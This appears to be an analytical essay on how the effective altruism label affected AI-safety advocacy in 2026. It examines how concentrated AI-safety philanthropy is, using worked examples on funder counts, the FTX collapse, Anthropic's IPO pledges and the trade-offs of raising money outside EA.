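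Peter Singer replied that the memo exaggerated his importance to EA and brought up his most controversial opinions on unrelated subjects without showing that they had influenced the movement. He cited a 2024 survey of about 1,850 effective altruists. In it, 61% would have put the movement's resources into reducing the present suffering of people and animals, while 35% preferred long-term causes, which at the time included AI safety. These figures are good evidence against the charge about future people, but they don't address the one about shrimp.

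Singer added that he had never been an AI "doomer" and had often criticised EA members for focusing too much on extinction. But he now considers controlling AI urgent, and fears that Trump will turn it into a partisan issue, as he did with climate change, and so make international cooperation impossible.

Zachary Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism saw the publicity as a chance to explain the movement. He told AFP, in an interview carried by the Khaleej Times, that EA's ideas were "just strange enough" for people to misinterpret, and that he would rather open up than retreat because people were now curious. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who heads Giving What We Can, thought it was good that EA had no leader, but admitted that "sometimes the story doesn't get told".

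Both replies may help EA, but they are less useful to someone who only wants a law on AI testing. A campaigner who spends an interview explaining that EA also pays for malaria nets has less time to explain why AI should be tested.

### What polls can show

Robinson writes that EA grew until 2022, when the FTX scandal damaged it badly, and that attendance at its New York conference suggests it is now recovering. But people who go to an EA conference mostly like EA already, so attendance is weak evidence of whether most people have heard of the movement, or whether the scandal changed their opinion of it.

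Journalists were still introducing EA as something unfamiliar in the autumn of 2026. Scribner's headline called it an "obscure philosophy", and AFP described it as once little known outside the technology world and some academic and political circles. Most voters therefore probably had no firm opinion of it before the attacks. The attacks may have changed this, because everyone who saw the Pentagon's slogan learned that EA exists and has something to do with AI.

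Effective altruism did well in Rethink Priorities' British experiment, so the name doesn't seem to repel people who encounter it without the politics. But the participants read a neutral description, and people who first heard of EA from a hostile memo might react quite differently.

In an Ipsos poll published in March 2026 and cited by Singer, 66% of American adults agreed that AI development should slow down. By then the public had had more than three years to hear about FTX, more than two to hear about Politico's investigation, and four months to hear about the "Doomer Industrial Complex". These stories evidently hadn't destroyed support for slowing down, but they could have reduced it, since nobody can tell from one poll whether the figure would have been higher without them. The poll also came too early to pick up any effect of the September attacks.

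An experiment could measure how EA's name affects support for a policy, which neither Singer's figure nor Sacks's comparison with China does. Researchers would describe the same proposal, such as government tests of powerful AI models before release, to two random groups of Americans, and tell only one group that EA donors were backing it. If support was 66% in the other group, they would need about 1,450 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop to 61% among those told about the donors. Open Philanthropy has already paid for branding experiments, so the cost shouldn't be an obstacle. The researchers could also tell some respondents that the backer was a technology company or a trade union, since people may distrust any rich or organised group that wants a law.

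The evidence about officials is more direct. Curi and Caputo report that when Anthropic's staff asked about a meeting between Amodei and Trump, White House officials advised against it because "Dario's a little too weird". EA may have contributed to that impression, but so might his politics, his manner or his warnings. Hostility to EA isn't confined to Republicans. A Democratic donor told the same reporters that what EA's members believe "is crazy", though the donor had a financial stake in an AI company.

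### Two attempts at distance

Anthropic has tried to distance itself from effective altruism. Daniela Amodei said in 2025 that she did not identify with the term, and Amanda Askell, an early employee, said that it was "not a theme of the organization". Dario Amodei has told interviewers that he isn't a member of the movement. This didn't persuade Sacks, Hegseth, the memo's writer or some critics on the left. The newsletter Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, which is unsympathetic to Trump, warned readers against admiring Anthropic for resisting the Pentagon, partly because the company is "aligned with Effective Altruists".

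The denials fail partly because someone can truthfully say that they don't call themselves an effective altruist and still have connections to the movement that critics can list. The Amodeis could stop using the movement's vocabulary, but they can't change who funded Anthropic in its early years. Moskovitz took part in a $124 million investment in 2021, and Bankman-Fried was also an early investor, as The Standard notes. By the autumn of 2023, Bordelon reported, one of Anthropic's four board members worked for Open Philanthropy, and Matheny had joined the trust that Anthropic had set up to help govern the company.

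Anthropic also tried to improve its relations with the White House. In October 2025, after criticism from Sacks, Dario Amodei published a post listing the company's government contracts and its support for Trump's AI plan, according to Axios' *Anthropic tries to defuse White House backlash* (2025). Less than five months later, the White House was preparing an order to remove Claude from the whole federal government, according to Axios' *White House readies executive order to weed out Anthropic* (2026). The dispute over surveillance and weapons came between these events, and it would have angered the Pentagon even if Anthropic had had no ties to effective altruism.

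Open Philanthropy's change of name hasn't hidden its connection to EA either. Ten months later, Scribner introduced it as "an EA-linked organization now known as Coefficient Giving".

The people behind Humans First tried to build something that looked quite unlike EA. It grew out of a project at the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group that Open Philanthropy had funded. It initially had supporters from both left and right. At a meeting in a New York church hall in March 2026, Joe Allen, an associate of the Trump ally Steve Bannon, appeared alongside an organiser who had become prominent in the anti-Trump Sunrise Movement. A month later the group rebranded itself as a campaign of "grassroots conservatives" for an "America First AI policy", led by Amy Kremer, who had helped to organise the rally beside the White House on 6 January 2021.

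The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* claimed that effective altruists had built a fake grassroots movement to infiltrate the right. Its author, Jordan Schachtel, reported that two employees of the Center for AI Safety had incorporated Humans First without advertising where they worked, and that the Center had received more than $12 million from Moskovitz's grantmaker. He also claimed that the real purpose was censorship, but offered little evidence beyond his distrust of the word "safety". He conceded that Bannon and the broadcaster Glenn Beck, who had signed a related declaration on AI, might have reached their views sincerely.

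Kremer rejected the charge in an interview for the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026). She said that Moskovitz hadn't given the Center money for several years, that Humans First had become independent before she joined, and that she had taken no money from him and didn't "know who he is". She said she got involved because of stories about chatbots manipulating children and helping adults commit crimes or kill themselves.

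Her answer addresses the money and her own motives, but not why the group's founders kept quiet about their employer, which was the most damaging part of Schachtel's article. The new identity may still have helped the group. On the day the Washington Examiner published the interview, more than 60 Trump loyalists, including Bannon, backed a Humans First letter asking Trump to examine and approve the most powerful AI models before their release. The Centre for Effective Altruism probably couldn't have collected those signatures. But some of the signatories already distrusted the technology companies and might have signed a similar letter from another group.

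Neither case shows how critics would treat an organisation with no ties to effective altruism. Anthropic had real connections to the movement, and Humans First began among people from an organisation that EA's largest donor had funded. The third premise may hold for groups that start outside the movement, but changing a name, spokesperson or vocabulary clearly isn't enough to make critics forget where an organisation came from.

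### Distance or disclosure

An organisation can honestly distance itself from EA by refusing its money and choosing different board members. Keeping the connection and hoping that nobody notices is much riskier. Suppose that a group would lose some support by announcing an EA donor, and three times as much if a journalist exposed the donor. On average, the group would then lose less by staying silent only if the chance of exposure were below one in three. Nobody knows the true ratio, but Schachtel uncovered the founders of Humans First within months, so the chance of exposure can't be very low.

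Useful disclosure would be specific. A campaign could list its founders and their employers when it was founded, give each large donor's share of its income, and say whether any donor can appoint staff or approve its positions. If a past donor has stopped giving, the campaign could publish the date of the last payment, which would be more convincing than Kremer's "several years".

Openness helps opponents as well as friends. Matheny's talk frankly described how effective altruists could gain influence, and his critics were quoting it eight years later. A conservative pastor might also refuse to sign a letter that named Moskovitz as its funder. But a pastor who signed and then learned about his funding from The Dossier would have reason to feel cheated, and might warn others away.

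CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, told Bordelon that Open Philanthropy was its largest donor and that it had complete freedom to choose its projects and recommendations. This openness kept critics from claiming to have discovered the source of its funding, but they could still doubt its freedom because nearly all of its money came from that source.

Disclosing ties to EA also suits Robinson's approach better than keeping a distance from it. If every successful AI safety group plays down its connection to EA, the public will hear about the connection mainly from people who think it sinister. The geneticist Nadav Brandes, who attended the New York conference, told AFP that without EA's "pioneers" nobody would take AI safety very seriously today. That is an exaggeration, but the movement can't get credit for its early work on AI if the people who benefited from that work won't mention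 it.

### Would opponents attack under another name?

The attacks on Anthropic in 2026 used several different charges:

| When | The charge | Reported in |
|---|---|---|
| Around the end of February | The company hides behind the rhetoric of EA | *Department of War* |
| By early March | The government shouldn't use "woke" AI | Axios |
| Mid-September | Calls for AI safety come from a "dystopian" ideology | Scribner |
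| 24 September | EA prefers shrimp to families | Curi and Caputo |
| 27 September | Amodei attacks Trump and has Democratic ties | Curi |

The last charge comes from a second document, which Curi (2026) reviewed in *Amodei critics target Trump with hit piece before White House dinner*. Its unknown writers wanted to turn Trump, who prizes loyalty, against Amodei before the two men had dinner. They accused Amodei of "a long record of attacking Trump" and mocked his prediction about job losses, partly in Trump's style of capital letters. Curi's account of the document doesn't mention EA, whereas the memo Axios had described three days earlier was mostly about the movement.

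Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, compared concern about AI safety to Marxism-Leninism (reported by Yáñez-Richards). He argued that in both cases a small group claims special knowledge of the future and decides that it must restrict everyone else for their own good. He could make the same argument against a safety campaign run by people outside effective altruism, such as retired generals.

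The administration's main stated objection to AI safety rules is that they would help China overtake the United States. A campaign to slow AI down would have to answer that argument whatever it called itself. A campaign for testing might have an easier time, because the administration has accepted some testing. In June 2025 it renamed the government's AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, while the commerce secretary complained about regulation and censorship. Less than a year later, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the government early access to their models for review by the renamed centre, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. In June 2026 Trump issued an order on AI security and a related memorandum. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) interprets them as a turn towards caution.

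Officials seem to have needed more than a change of label from "safety" to "security" before they changed policy; they needed a danger they could see. The institute got its new name in June 2025, but the policy changed the following spring, after Anthropic had built Mythos, a model so good at finding security flaws that the company withheld it from the public. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) attributes the change to Mythos and similar models. A more acceptable name may still have made it easier for officials to change their minds.

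Some opponents also have a financial interest that a change of name won't remove. Leading the Future, a $100 million political fund that promotes AI, chose the New York politician Alex Bores as its first target because he had sponsored a law requiring AI safety standards. He was then far from the front of a crowded race for Congress. According to Semafor's *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, the attack boosted his campaign. When voters distrust the AI industry, an attack from it can help a candidate more than a careful choice of name.

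## How few funders there are and how independent they are

Critics are right that AI safety's money comes from a few billionaires, and this is also a risk for the groups they fund. A laboratory with one donor may have to close if that donor goes bankrupt, loses interest or dislikes its findings. A second donor makes it safer only if the two are unlikely to lose their money or change their minds at the same time. Two donors who own shares in the same company, for example, could both lose their money if it fails.

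### How to count funders

A list of donors gives a poor idea of how concentrated the money is, because someone who gives $1,000 takes up as much room on it as someone who gives $1 billion. The effective number of funders is a better measure. It is one divided by the sum of the squared funding shares. Four funders who each give a quarter of the money produce 1 ÷ (4 × 0.25²) = 4, as one would expect, and the figure falls as the shares become less equal. In an invented field where five funders give 50%, 20%, 10%, 10% and 10%:

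0.25 + 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.32

1 ÷ 0.32 = about 3.1

Now suppose the two largest funders made their money from the same company, so their fortunes rise and fall together. If they count as one funder with a 70% share, the sum of the squares is 0.49 + 0.03 = 0.52, and the effective number drops to about 1.9.

Counting them as one is crude, since fortunes usually move together only partly. Statisticians measure this with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 for unrelated fortunes and 1 for fortunes that move in lockstep. If n equal funders have equally variable fortunes, and every pair has the same correlation, their combined giving is as steady as that of this many unrelated funders:

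n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

If the correlation between funders' giving is 0.5, two funders make a charity's income about as safe as 1.3 independent ones would, and a thousand make it only about as safe as two would. So after the first few donors from one company, adding more of its employees does little to make the charity's income safer.

These formulas cover only money, and donors with unrelated fortunes may still think alike. If a shipping heir and a software founder follow the same adviser, an applicant whom the adviser dislikes will get nothing from either. Conversely, much of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's money comes from Jaan Tallinn, but several panels can look at an application and disagree about it.

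### Who pays

In late 2024 a member of the EA Forum roughly estimated that 89% of EA funding came from Open Philanthropy. The member added up the 2023 figures they could find, which came to $691 million from Open Philanthropy and about $87 million from everyone else.

The biggest omission was GiveWell, which had moved $318 million. The member left it out because many of its donors aren't effective altruists and some of its money came from Open Philanthropy. Including all of GiveWell's money lowers Open Philanthropy's share to 63%. Smaller omissions have little effect on the share. The count included $15 million for individual donors, and a reader replied that Giving What We Can's website alone had handled about $34 million in a year. Using that figure lowers the share only to 87%.

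The count also missed some outside donors. One reader's employer was staffed almost entirely by effective altruists, but its main donor was unlikely to appear on any list of EA funders. The count also included funding for malaria and chicken welfare, so it can't establish who funds existential risk work.

Lucas Moore estimates that Coefficient Giving moved about $500 million of the $600 million that went to global catastrophic risks in 2025. That is 83%, which gives an effective number of funders of about 1.4. The table also includes what is known about 2026. The second row for 2025 is Moore's total minus Coefficient's AI commitments, so it is very approximate.

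| Source and cause | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient, AI | $351m | over $1bn expected |
| Coefficient, biosecurity and other catastrophic risks | about $150m | over $150m for biosecurity by the autumn |
| Other EA-linked funders, all catastrophic risks | about $100m | no total yet |
| OpenAI Foundation, all causes | about $41m | at least $1bn promised |

None of these figures separates out nuclear war, where the MacArthur Foundation, once a leading donor, has stopped giving.

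If the smaller EA funders repeat their 2025 total, Coefficient's share for 2026 will be about 92% and the effective number of funders about 1.2. If the OpenAI Foundation also spent a quarter of its $1 billion on catastrophic risks, Coefficient's share would fall to 77% and the effective number would rise to 1.6, but the quarter is only a guess.

Coefficient, though, mostly directs other people's money. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post from its staff, expects about $1 billion of AI grants in 2026 to come from Good Ventures, Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation. Coefficient also advises dozens of other AI safety funders, some of whom could give billions. More such funders would make the field less dependent on one couple's wealth, but would leave many of the decisions with the same staff. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) guessed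 that only 30 to 60 people worldwide were doing the job.

These shares exclude what governments and AI companies spend on safety work. Groups that investigate AI companies, or campaign for laws that ministers dislike, have far fewer possible sources of money than a chemist who studies vaccines, so the concentration of private money matters most to them.

The organisations can't all reduce their dependence on the largest funder by looking harder for other donors. If one funder supplies 89% of a movement's money, its organisations get an average of 89% of their income from that funder, weighted by budget size. One organisation can lower its own percentage by persuading a small donor to switch from another organisation, but that raises the other organisation's percentage. The average falls only if new money comes in or the largest funder gives less.

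### The collapse of FTX

A new funder, Sam Bankman-Fried's Future Fund, opened in February 2022 and said it hoped to give away at least $100 million that year, and perhaps as much as $1 billion. By September it had announced commitments of about $160 million. Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving* puts the fund's grants at $132 million, about $32 million of that for AI safety, but the site is a compilation and not a very strong source.

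FTX went bankrupt in November. The fund's staff resigned within days and warned that the fund would probably be unable to pay many of the grants it had promised. A researcher who had left a job because of a promised grant could end up with neither the job nor the grant.

Groups that had already received money from FTX could lose it too. When a company fails, the people who wind it up can sometimes reclaim its gifts to repay creditors, even if the charities didn't know anything was wrong. Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours, agreed to return about $26.8 million. A charity that had hired people with an FTX grant and then had to repay it could end up worse off than if it had never received the grant.

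According to one claim, about 85% of EA funding had come from two fortunes, Moskovitz's and Bankman-Fried's. The figure depends on whether one counts wealth or grants, because Bankman-Fried's fortune rivalled Moskovitz's on paper but his Future Fund lasted only nine months. If the claim is right and the two men's shares were equal, losing one of them would have cut funding by 42.5% and raised the other's share from 42.5% to 74%.

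The two fortunes also fell in the same year. Shares in Meta, Facebook's parent company, lost nearly two-thirds of their value in 2022, so Moskovitz had less money to replace the missing grants. Open Philanthropy rescued some of the groups that had lost funding, but this took staff time as well as money. One employee who had just begun making grants for technical AI safety worked full-time on the rescue until late January. Until then, proposals unrelated to FTX had to compete with the rescue for attention.

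### Good Ventures withdraws from some causes

Donors can stop funding a cause even when they still have the money. In mid-2024, Good Ventures decided to stop funding several kinds of work that Open Philanthropy had supported, including wild animal welfare, the welfare of invertebrates such as shrimp, and research on digital minds.

Moskovitz discussed the decision on the EA Forum. He said that, besides money, unusual causes used up his limited attention, energy and reputation, because critics could hold each cause against him and he would have to defend it. He wanted to defend fewer things and hoped other donors would take over some of the causes he was leaving.

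He was right about the critics. Two years later, the memo circulating in the White House accused effective altruists of putting shrimp before families. But his reasons had little to do with whether the work was any good, so an organisation studying digital minds could have met every target in its grant and still been refused another.

The episode also showed a weakness in relying on a large professional grantmaker. Open Philanthropy's dozens of specialists compared projects with great care, but one couple owned most of the money, and the specialists could spend it only on causes the couple would accept. The specialists were therefore less independent than they could appear from outside.

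A group rejected because it would embarrass the donor may never find out. Someone on the funder's catastrophic-risk team has pointed out that the funder rejects the vast majority of proposals, for many different reasons, so nobody can infer the reason from a refusal. That's fair, and it protects weak applicants from unkind guesses.

The withdrawal barely affected the largest existential risk programmes, and Coefficient's grants for AI and biosecurity have grown a great deal since then. But these programmes could be vulnerable in the same way. In 2024 Moskovitz wanted to avoid ridicule over shrimp welfare. By the autumn of 2026, administration officials were attacking AI safety, so a donor who wanted to avoid trouble might now drop AI campaigners before animal researchers.

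Cameron Meyer Shorb runs Wild Animal Initiative, which funds research in one of the fields that Good Ventures left. He told the Associated Press that effective altruists had learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder, according to WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. He expected quite a bit of new support for animals, with midsize donors playing a disproportionate role. Many of those donors may come from AI companies.

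### The new money from AI companies

All seven co-founders of Anthropic have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. In March 2026, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* used a Forbes estimate that each co-founder owned 1.8% of the company, which investors then valued at $380 billion. On those figures, the pledges were worth about $5.4 billion each, or $37.8 billion together. Transformer called this nearly ten times what Coefficient had ever given away. But according to an Associated Press article carried by WFTV, Coefficient has directed more than $8 billion since 2014, which would make the pledges worth less than five times its total giving.

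Anthropic then listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. WFTV reports that this made the pledge worth $112 billion. The last two figures in the table are that $112 billion scaled by the share prices in WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026).

| When | Share price | Value of the founders' pledge |
|---|---|---|
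| March 2026 estimate | not yet listed | $37.8bn |
| Price set for the listing | $83 | $112bn |
| First trade | $111.50 | about $150bn |
| End of the first day | $97.17 | about $131bn |

The pledge lost about $19 billion in value between the first trade and the close, more than 30 times what EA-linked funders spent on all catastrophic risks in 2025.

Most of this wealth is still in shares. The founders sold just over 23 million shares in the listing for about $1.9 billion before tax, while The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) puts their combined stake at nearly $150 billion. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027. The founders promised to give to charity, but that could mean malaria nets or a children's hospital instead of existential risk prevention. Peter Singer told the Associated Press that the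 new wealth was a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity to reduce extreme poverty.

Anthropic plans to put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new 'public benefit fund'*, about 20% of the company will go to public purposes through the founders' pledge, this fund and a scheme that matches employees' donations. The founders' pledge accounts for about 8%, which leaves roughly 7%, or about $100 billion at the listing price, for the employees' scheme.

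Olson (2026) reports in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* that Anthropic will wholly own the fund and keep much of its AI safety work in-house. The fund is meant for other kinds of giving, possibly including help for workers whose jobs AI affects, so outside safety researchers may not receive much of it.

The fund would also grow faster than the company. For each 50% rise in Anthropic's value above a baseline the company hasn't yet disclosed, the board may add another 2% of the shares. If Anthropic's value rose from 100 at the baseline to 150, the fund's stake could grow from 5% to 7%, more than doubling its value from 5 to 10.5.

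The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, held about $167 billion in OpenAI equity and share rights at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). Its grants that year came to about $41 million, or about $1 for every $4,000 it held. In March 2026 its chair, Bret Taylor, said it would invest at least $1 billion that year, as Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation's $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) reports. It had already pledged $25 billion to health and "AI resilience", but that pledge has no time frame, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026).

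The OpenAI Foundation lists AI resilience as one of three priority programmes on its website. The programme covers safer models and preparation for biological threats, both of which could reduce existential risk, but also making chatbots safer for young people.

Alexander Berger of Coefficient expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both list their shares. OpenAI had not done so when Anthropic's shares began trading. If 2% of the $40 billion went to existential risk, that would be $800 million a year, more than EA-linked funders gave to all catastrophic risks in 2025.

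### Donors who depend on the industry

Whether this money makes the field more independent depends on the project. It clearly makes a pandemic laboratory more independent, because the director can ask an Anthropic engineer for funding if Good Ventures loses interest, and neither the engineer nor Anthropic has much stake in what the laboratory discovers about viruses.

A group that tests Anthropic's models could have a conflict of interest even if it owns no Anthropic shares, because a harsh report would make any donors who work at the company poorer. In February 2026 Anthropic updated its safety policy to recommend that AI companies have independent bodies review their safety claims, and it required those bodies to have no financial interest in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the policy, has acknowledged that the company's employees could be a major source of donations for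 the kinds of non-profits that might do the reviewing.

This can matter even if donors never threaten anyone. One EA Forum user predicted that people in the industry would be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them" and would favour charities that suit their interests. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype* reports that on the day of the listing, protesters outside Anthropic's headquarters called for a ban on self-improving AI systems. Few of the company's new millionaires seem likely to fund such protests. Karnofsky has argued for measures that reduce risk without slowing companies down. He may sincerely think these are the most practical measures, but they also cost shareholders the least.

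The OpenAI Foundation has an even closer tie. Taylor chairs both the foundation and OpenAI's board, and Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, leads the foundation's resilience programme. Because the foundation can appoint the company's directors, it could in principle make OpenAI safer without giving any grants. But an outsider who wants to investigate OpenAI would be asking people who run it for money.

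Older donors have ties to AI companies as well. Forbes India's *Change agents* reports that Moskovitz and Tuna's stake in Anthropic was worth about $500 million in November 2025. They had moved it into a non-profit earlier that year, partly to dispel the impression of a conflict of interest. The stake was then only about 2% of the roughly $21 billion in Moskovitz's personal fortune and the couple's foundation, though it must have grown a lot since. They no longer profit personally if Anthropic does well, but their charitable budget still grows. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her organisation because it serves Anthropic's interests. Transformer reported the accusation and disclosed that its main funder is Coefficient.

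A refusal to fund one campaign is weak evidence of bias, because Coefficient turns down most applicants. It has also funded tough scrutiny, including through a grant to Redwood Research, which analysed the Hugging Face attack. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, warned that funding for independent scrutiny of frontier AI is coming to depend on the market value of the companies being scrutinised. This warning applies more to future funding than to the money that paid for Redwood, most of which traces back to Facebook.

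More donors won't help much if they all give to the same groups. In *The Flood*, Leicht argues that Washington has only a handful of AI safety advocacy organisations able to absorb large sums, and that most of them think alike about tactics. He worries that lab employees will either pour money into these few groups and provoke a backlash, or give nothing. A thousand new donors could then produce one very rich lobby that opponents could easily attack.

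### If AI valuations crash

In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Austin Chen (2026) asked how likely Anthropic, OpenAI and similar companies were to lose something like 80% of their value or revenue within two years. Chen wrote the questions in October for a summit on AI safety strategy and published them a week after Anthropic's listing, with comments from about five people. One commenter got an estimate of 10% from Claude and thought the true figure was, if anything, higher. Nobody offered a proper forecast, so the 10% is useful mainly for illustration.

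A 10% chance of losing 80% of the money is an expected loss of 8%, which any charity could survive, but every AI-linked donor would lose the 80% in the same month. Chen suspected that Tallinn and Moskovitz were heavily exposed to AI too. Tallinn has described his policy as roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety, and has said it resembles Moskovitz's.

A crash of that size would cut the Anthropic founders' pledge from $112 billion to about $22 billion. That is still 37 times what EA-linked funders gave to catastrophic risks in 2025, so a charity that had stayed the same size might be barely affected. The charities at risk are those that hire in expectation of the new money. A laboratory that hires 50 people because a donor has promised it shares worth $30 million would be in trouble if the shares fell to $6 million before the donor sold them.

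Organizations that survived a collapse probably wouldn't have to return donations, unlike FTX's grantees. Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting biological threats and has written about the coming donations, told Transformer that gifts from legitimately earned shares would be safe even if the whole industry collapsed. Anthropic also has a real business, with revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026.

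One commenter on Chen's questions thought the loss might not matter much, because money for AI safety would be less useful if AI had stalled. Conversely, if AI becomes more powerful and more dangerous, AI shares should rise and give safety donors more to spend, which is the best argument for Tallinn's policy.

It works only when share prices and danger move together, and they may not. Chen suggested one exception, in which the government shuts down Anthropic in favour of a rival's system. Anthropic's donors would lose most of their money, but AI could be as dangerous as before. A price war could have the same effect if cheap open models wiped out the companies' profits and everybody kept using them. A fall in AI shares also wouldn't make a pandemic less likely, so a biosecurity laboratory funded by AI fortunes could lose its income while its work was still needed.

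Donors could reduce these risks by selling some shares early and paying for several years of work in advance. A laboratory with three years' salaries in the bank could keep going through a crash and publish a critical report without worrying about next year's grant. The donors would give up some gains if AI shares kept rising. They would also have to accept that a group they had already paid might use the money to criticise the company that made them rich.

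## Raising money inside or outside effective altruism

A director raising money for next year's salaries can't reduce donors' dependence on AI shares, but can choose whom to ask. EA's funders already understand the work, but they usually have to turn down one safety project to pay for another. General foundations, governments, companies and the public are harder to persuade, though their money is more likely to be new to the field.

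### What each kind of funder offers

EA funders are most accommodating to small and unusual projects. In July 2026 Oliver Habryka, who runs the non-profit Lightcone Infrastructure, launched a platform where several donors fund projects together. According to *Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026), applicants fill in four sections: their current work, how they would use the money, who is involved, and practical details. Individuals, companies and political non-profits can apply. Habryka promised recommendations about two months after the first deadline, and the money within another month.

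EA Funds, a grantmaker housed at the Centre for Effective Altruism, opened the Transformative AI Fund in 2026 for early-stage projects. The fund aims to take applications at any time and typically gives less than $150,000. It published no response times at launch because its new team didn't yet know what it could promise. It supports nuclear and biosecurity work only where AI is involved, so a laboratory that tests sewage for new viruses would need another funder.

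Founders with bigger plans can apply to Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, a call for ambitious AI safety initiatives. It offers up to $2 million to develop an idea and up to $20 million to build an organisation, with more for exceptional teams.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund takes six to eight months to complete a grant round. It offers faster funding through "speculation grants", which trusted individuals approve and which usually arrive within a month of approval. Applicants normally need a speculation grant before the fund will evaluate their application. The fund reports that over 95% of the applications it evaluated in past rounds had received one, but this isn't a success rate because it leaves out most of the applicants the fund turned away. Non-profits need charity status or a sponsor that has it.

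A small project may find nobody to apply to outside EA. In late 2024 a manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, which made small grants for work on catastrophic risks, listed the alternatives for AI safety researchers. Most major funders had minimum grants in the hundreds of thousands of dollars. A programme from Schmidt Futures, the former Google chief's philanthropy, excluded research on catastrophic risks. Schemes from the British government and OpenAI tended to be short-lived and often had high minimums too. The manager was asking for donations at the time, so may have slightly understated the alternatives.

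Large foundations have their own interests. Humanity AI, a $500 million coalition of funders, made $18 million of grants in its first round. *Humanity AI's First $18M*, an article on Granted AI's commercial blog about grants, reports that the largest was $3 million for a project that works through public libraries to involve communities in decisions about AI. A laboratory that studies whether AI systems might escape human control would have to change its plans a good deal to fit among such grants.

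Reporting can be a bigger obstacle than the application. Campos and Schiff note in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* that governments and private foundations increasingly ask for evaluation plans, cost-benefit analyses or randomised trials. Unlike a clinic, which can count the children it vaccinated, a group that tries to prevent an unprecedented disaster can't count the disasters it prevented. If it instead reports how many workshops it held, it may end up holding too many.

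| Funder | Speed and size | Restrictions and reporting | Unusual ideas | Effect on reputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EA funders | About a month to eight months; thousands to millions of dollars | Short forms, few measured targets | Often welcome | Exposes the group to attacks on EA |
| General foundations | Often slow; can be millions | The foundation's own themes, formal evaluation | Harder to sell | Reassures many outsiders |
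| Governments | Fixed deadlines, often high minimums | Audits and ministers' priorities | Rare | Adds authority, but critics may doubt the group's independence |
| AI companies | Can be quick and large | The company's own research needs | Mostly technical ones | Weakens criticism of the company |
| Small donors | Slow to build up; small sums | Very few | Depends on the audience | Evidence of public support |

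The table is a rough guide, with exceptions in every row. It also leaves out the chance of success, which hardly any funder publishes.

### A model of one grant

A slow and fussy funder may still be worth approaching if its money would otherwise have done little good. To weigh the two, let *b* be the value of a dollar to the organisation's work and *a* its value in the donor's alternative use. Let *c* be the cost of raising the dollar, and *d* the share of its value lost to mission drift, meaning changes the organisation makes to its programme to suit the funder. Then:

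net gain = b × (1 − c − d) − a

c = cost of a bid ÷ (chance of success × size of the grant)

Suppose an outside foundation offers $1 million, a bid costs $20,000 in staff time, and the chance of success is 10%. Then *c* is 20,000 ÷ (0.1 × 1,000,000) = 0.2. All the numbers here are invented.

| | Inside EA | Outside EA |
|---|---|---|
| Value to the organisation, b | 1 | 1 |
| Value in the donor's alternative use, a | 0.9 | 0.2 |
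| Cost of raising it, c | 0.03 | 0.2 |
| Lost to mission drift, d | 0 | 0.25 |
| Net gain | 0.07 | 0.35 |

The dollar raised outside effective altruism does five times as much additional good as the one raised inside, even though almost half of its value is lost. It does more additional good than the inside dollar until the loss from mission drift reaches 53% of its value, and at 60% it does no additional good.

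An organisation that considers only its own survival ignores *a*, because it never sees the project the donor would have funded instead. It compares 0.97 with 0.55 and applies to the EA funder. This is a reasonable way to keep a laboratory open, but if every director does this, directors will spend most of their effort competing for the same money.

People who do count *a* will disagree about its size. Suppose the outside foundation would otherwise have paid for a children's hospital. An effective altruist might value that at 0.2, while the hospital's doctors might say 0.8, in which case the grant does harm (0.55 − 0.8 = −0.25). People inside EA have less to disagree about, since funders try to make their last dollar do about as much good in each cause as in the others. Coefficient's global health teams, for example, want each dollar to produce benefits worth at least 1,000 of Coefficient's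 own units, according to a passage quoted by Zvi (2026). A project that barely reaches that bar probably displaces another that also reached it, so *a* is nearly as large as *b*.

The cost of bidding hurts small organisations most. If the same $20,000 bid were for a $100,000 grant, it would cost $2 on average for every dollar raised. Even the $1 million grant is risky for a group with $60,000 in the bank, which can afford only three bids. If the results are independent, there is a 73% chance that all three fail, so most groups in this position would run out of money even though the average return looks fine.

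Some of the cost of fundraising falls on others. If 100 organisations each spend $50,000 competing for the same $10 million, together they spend $5 million, half the amount available. One forum member feared something like this when charities began looking for donors at Anthropic. Many of its employees would rather choose a fund they trust than hear pitches from hundreds of groups.

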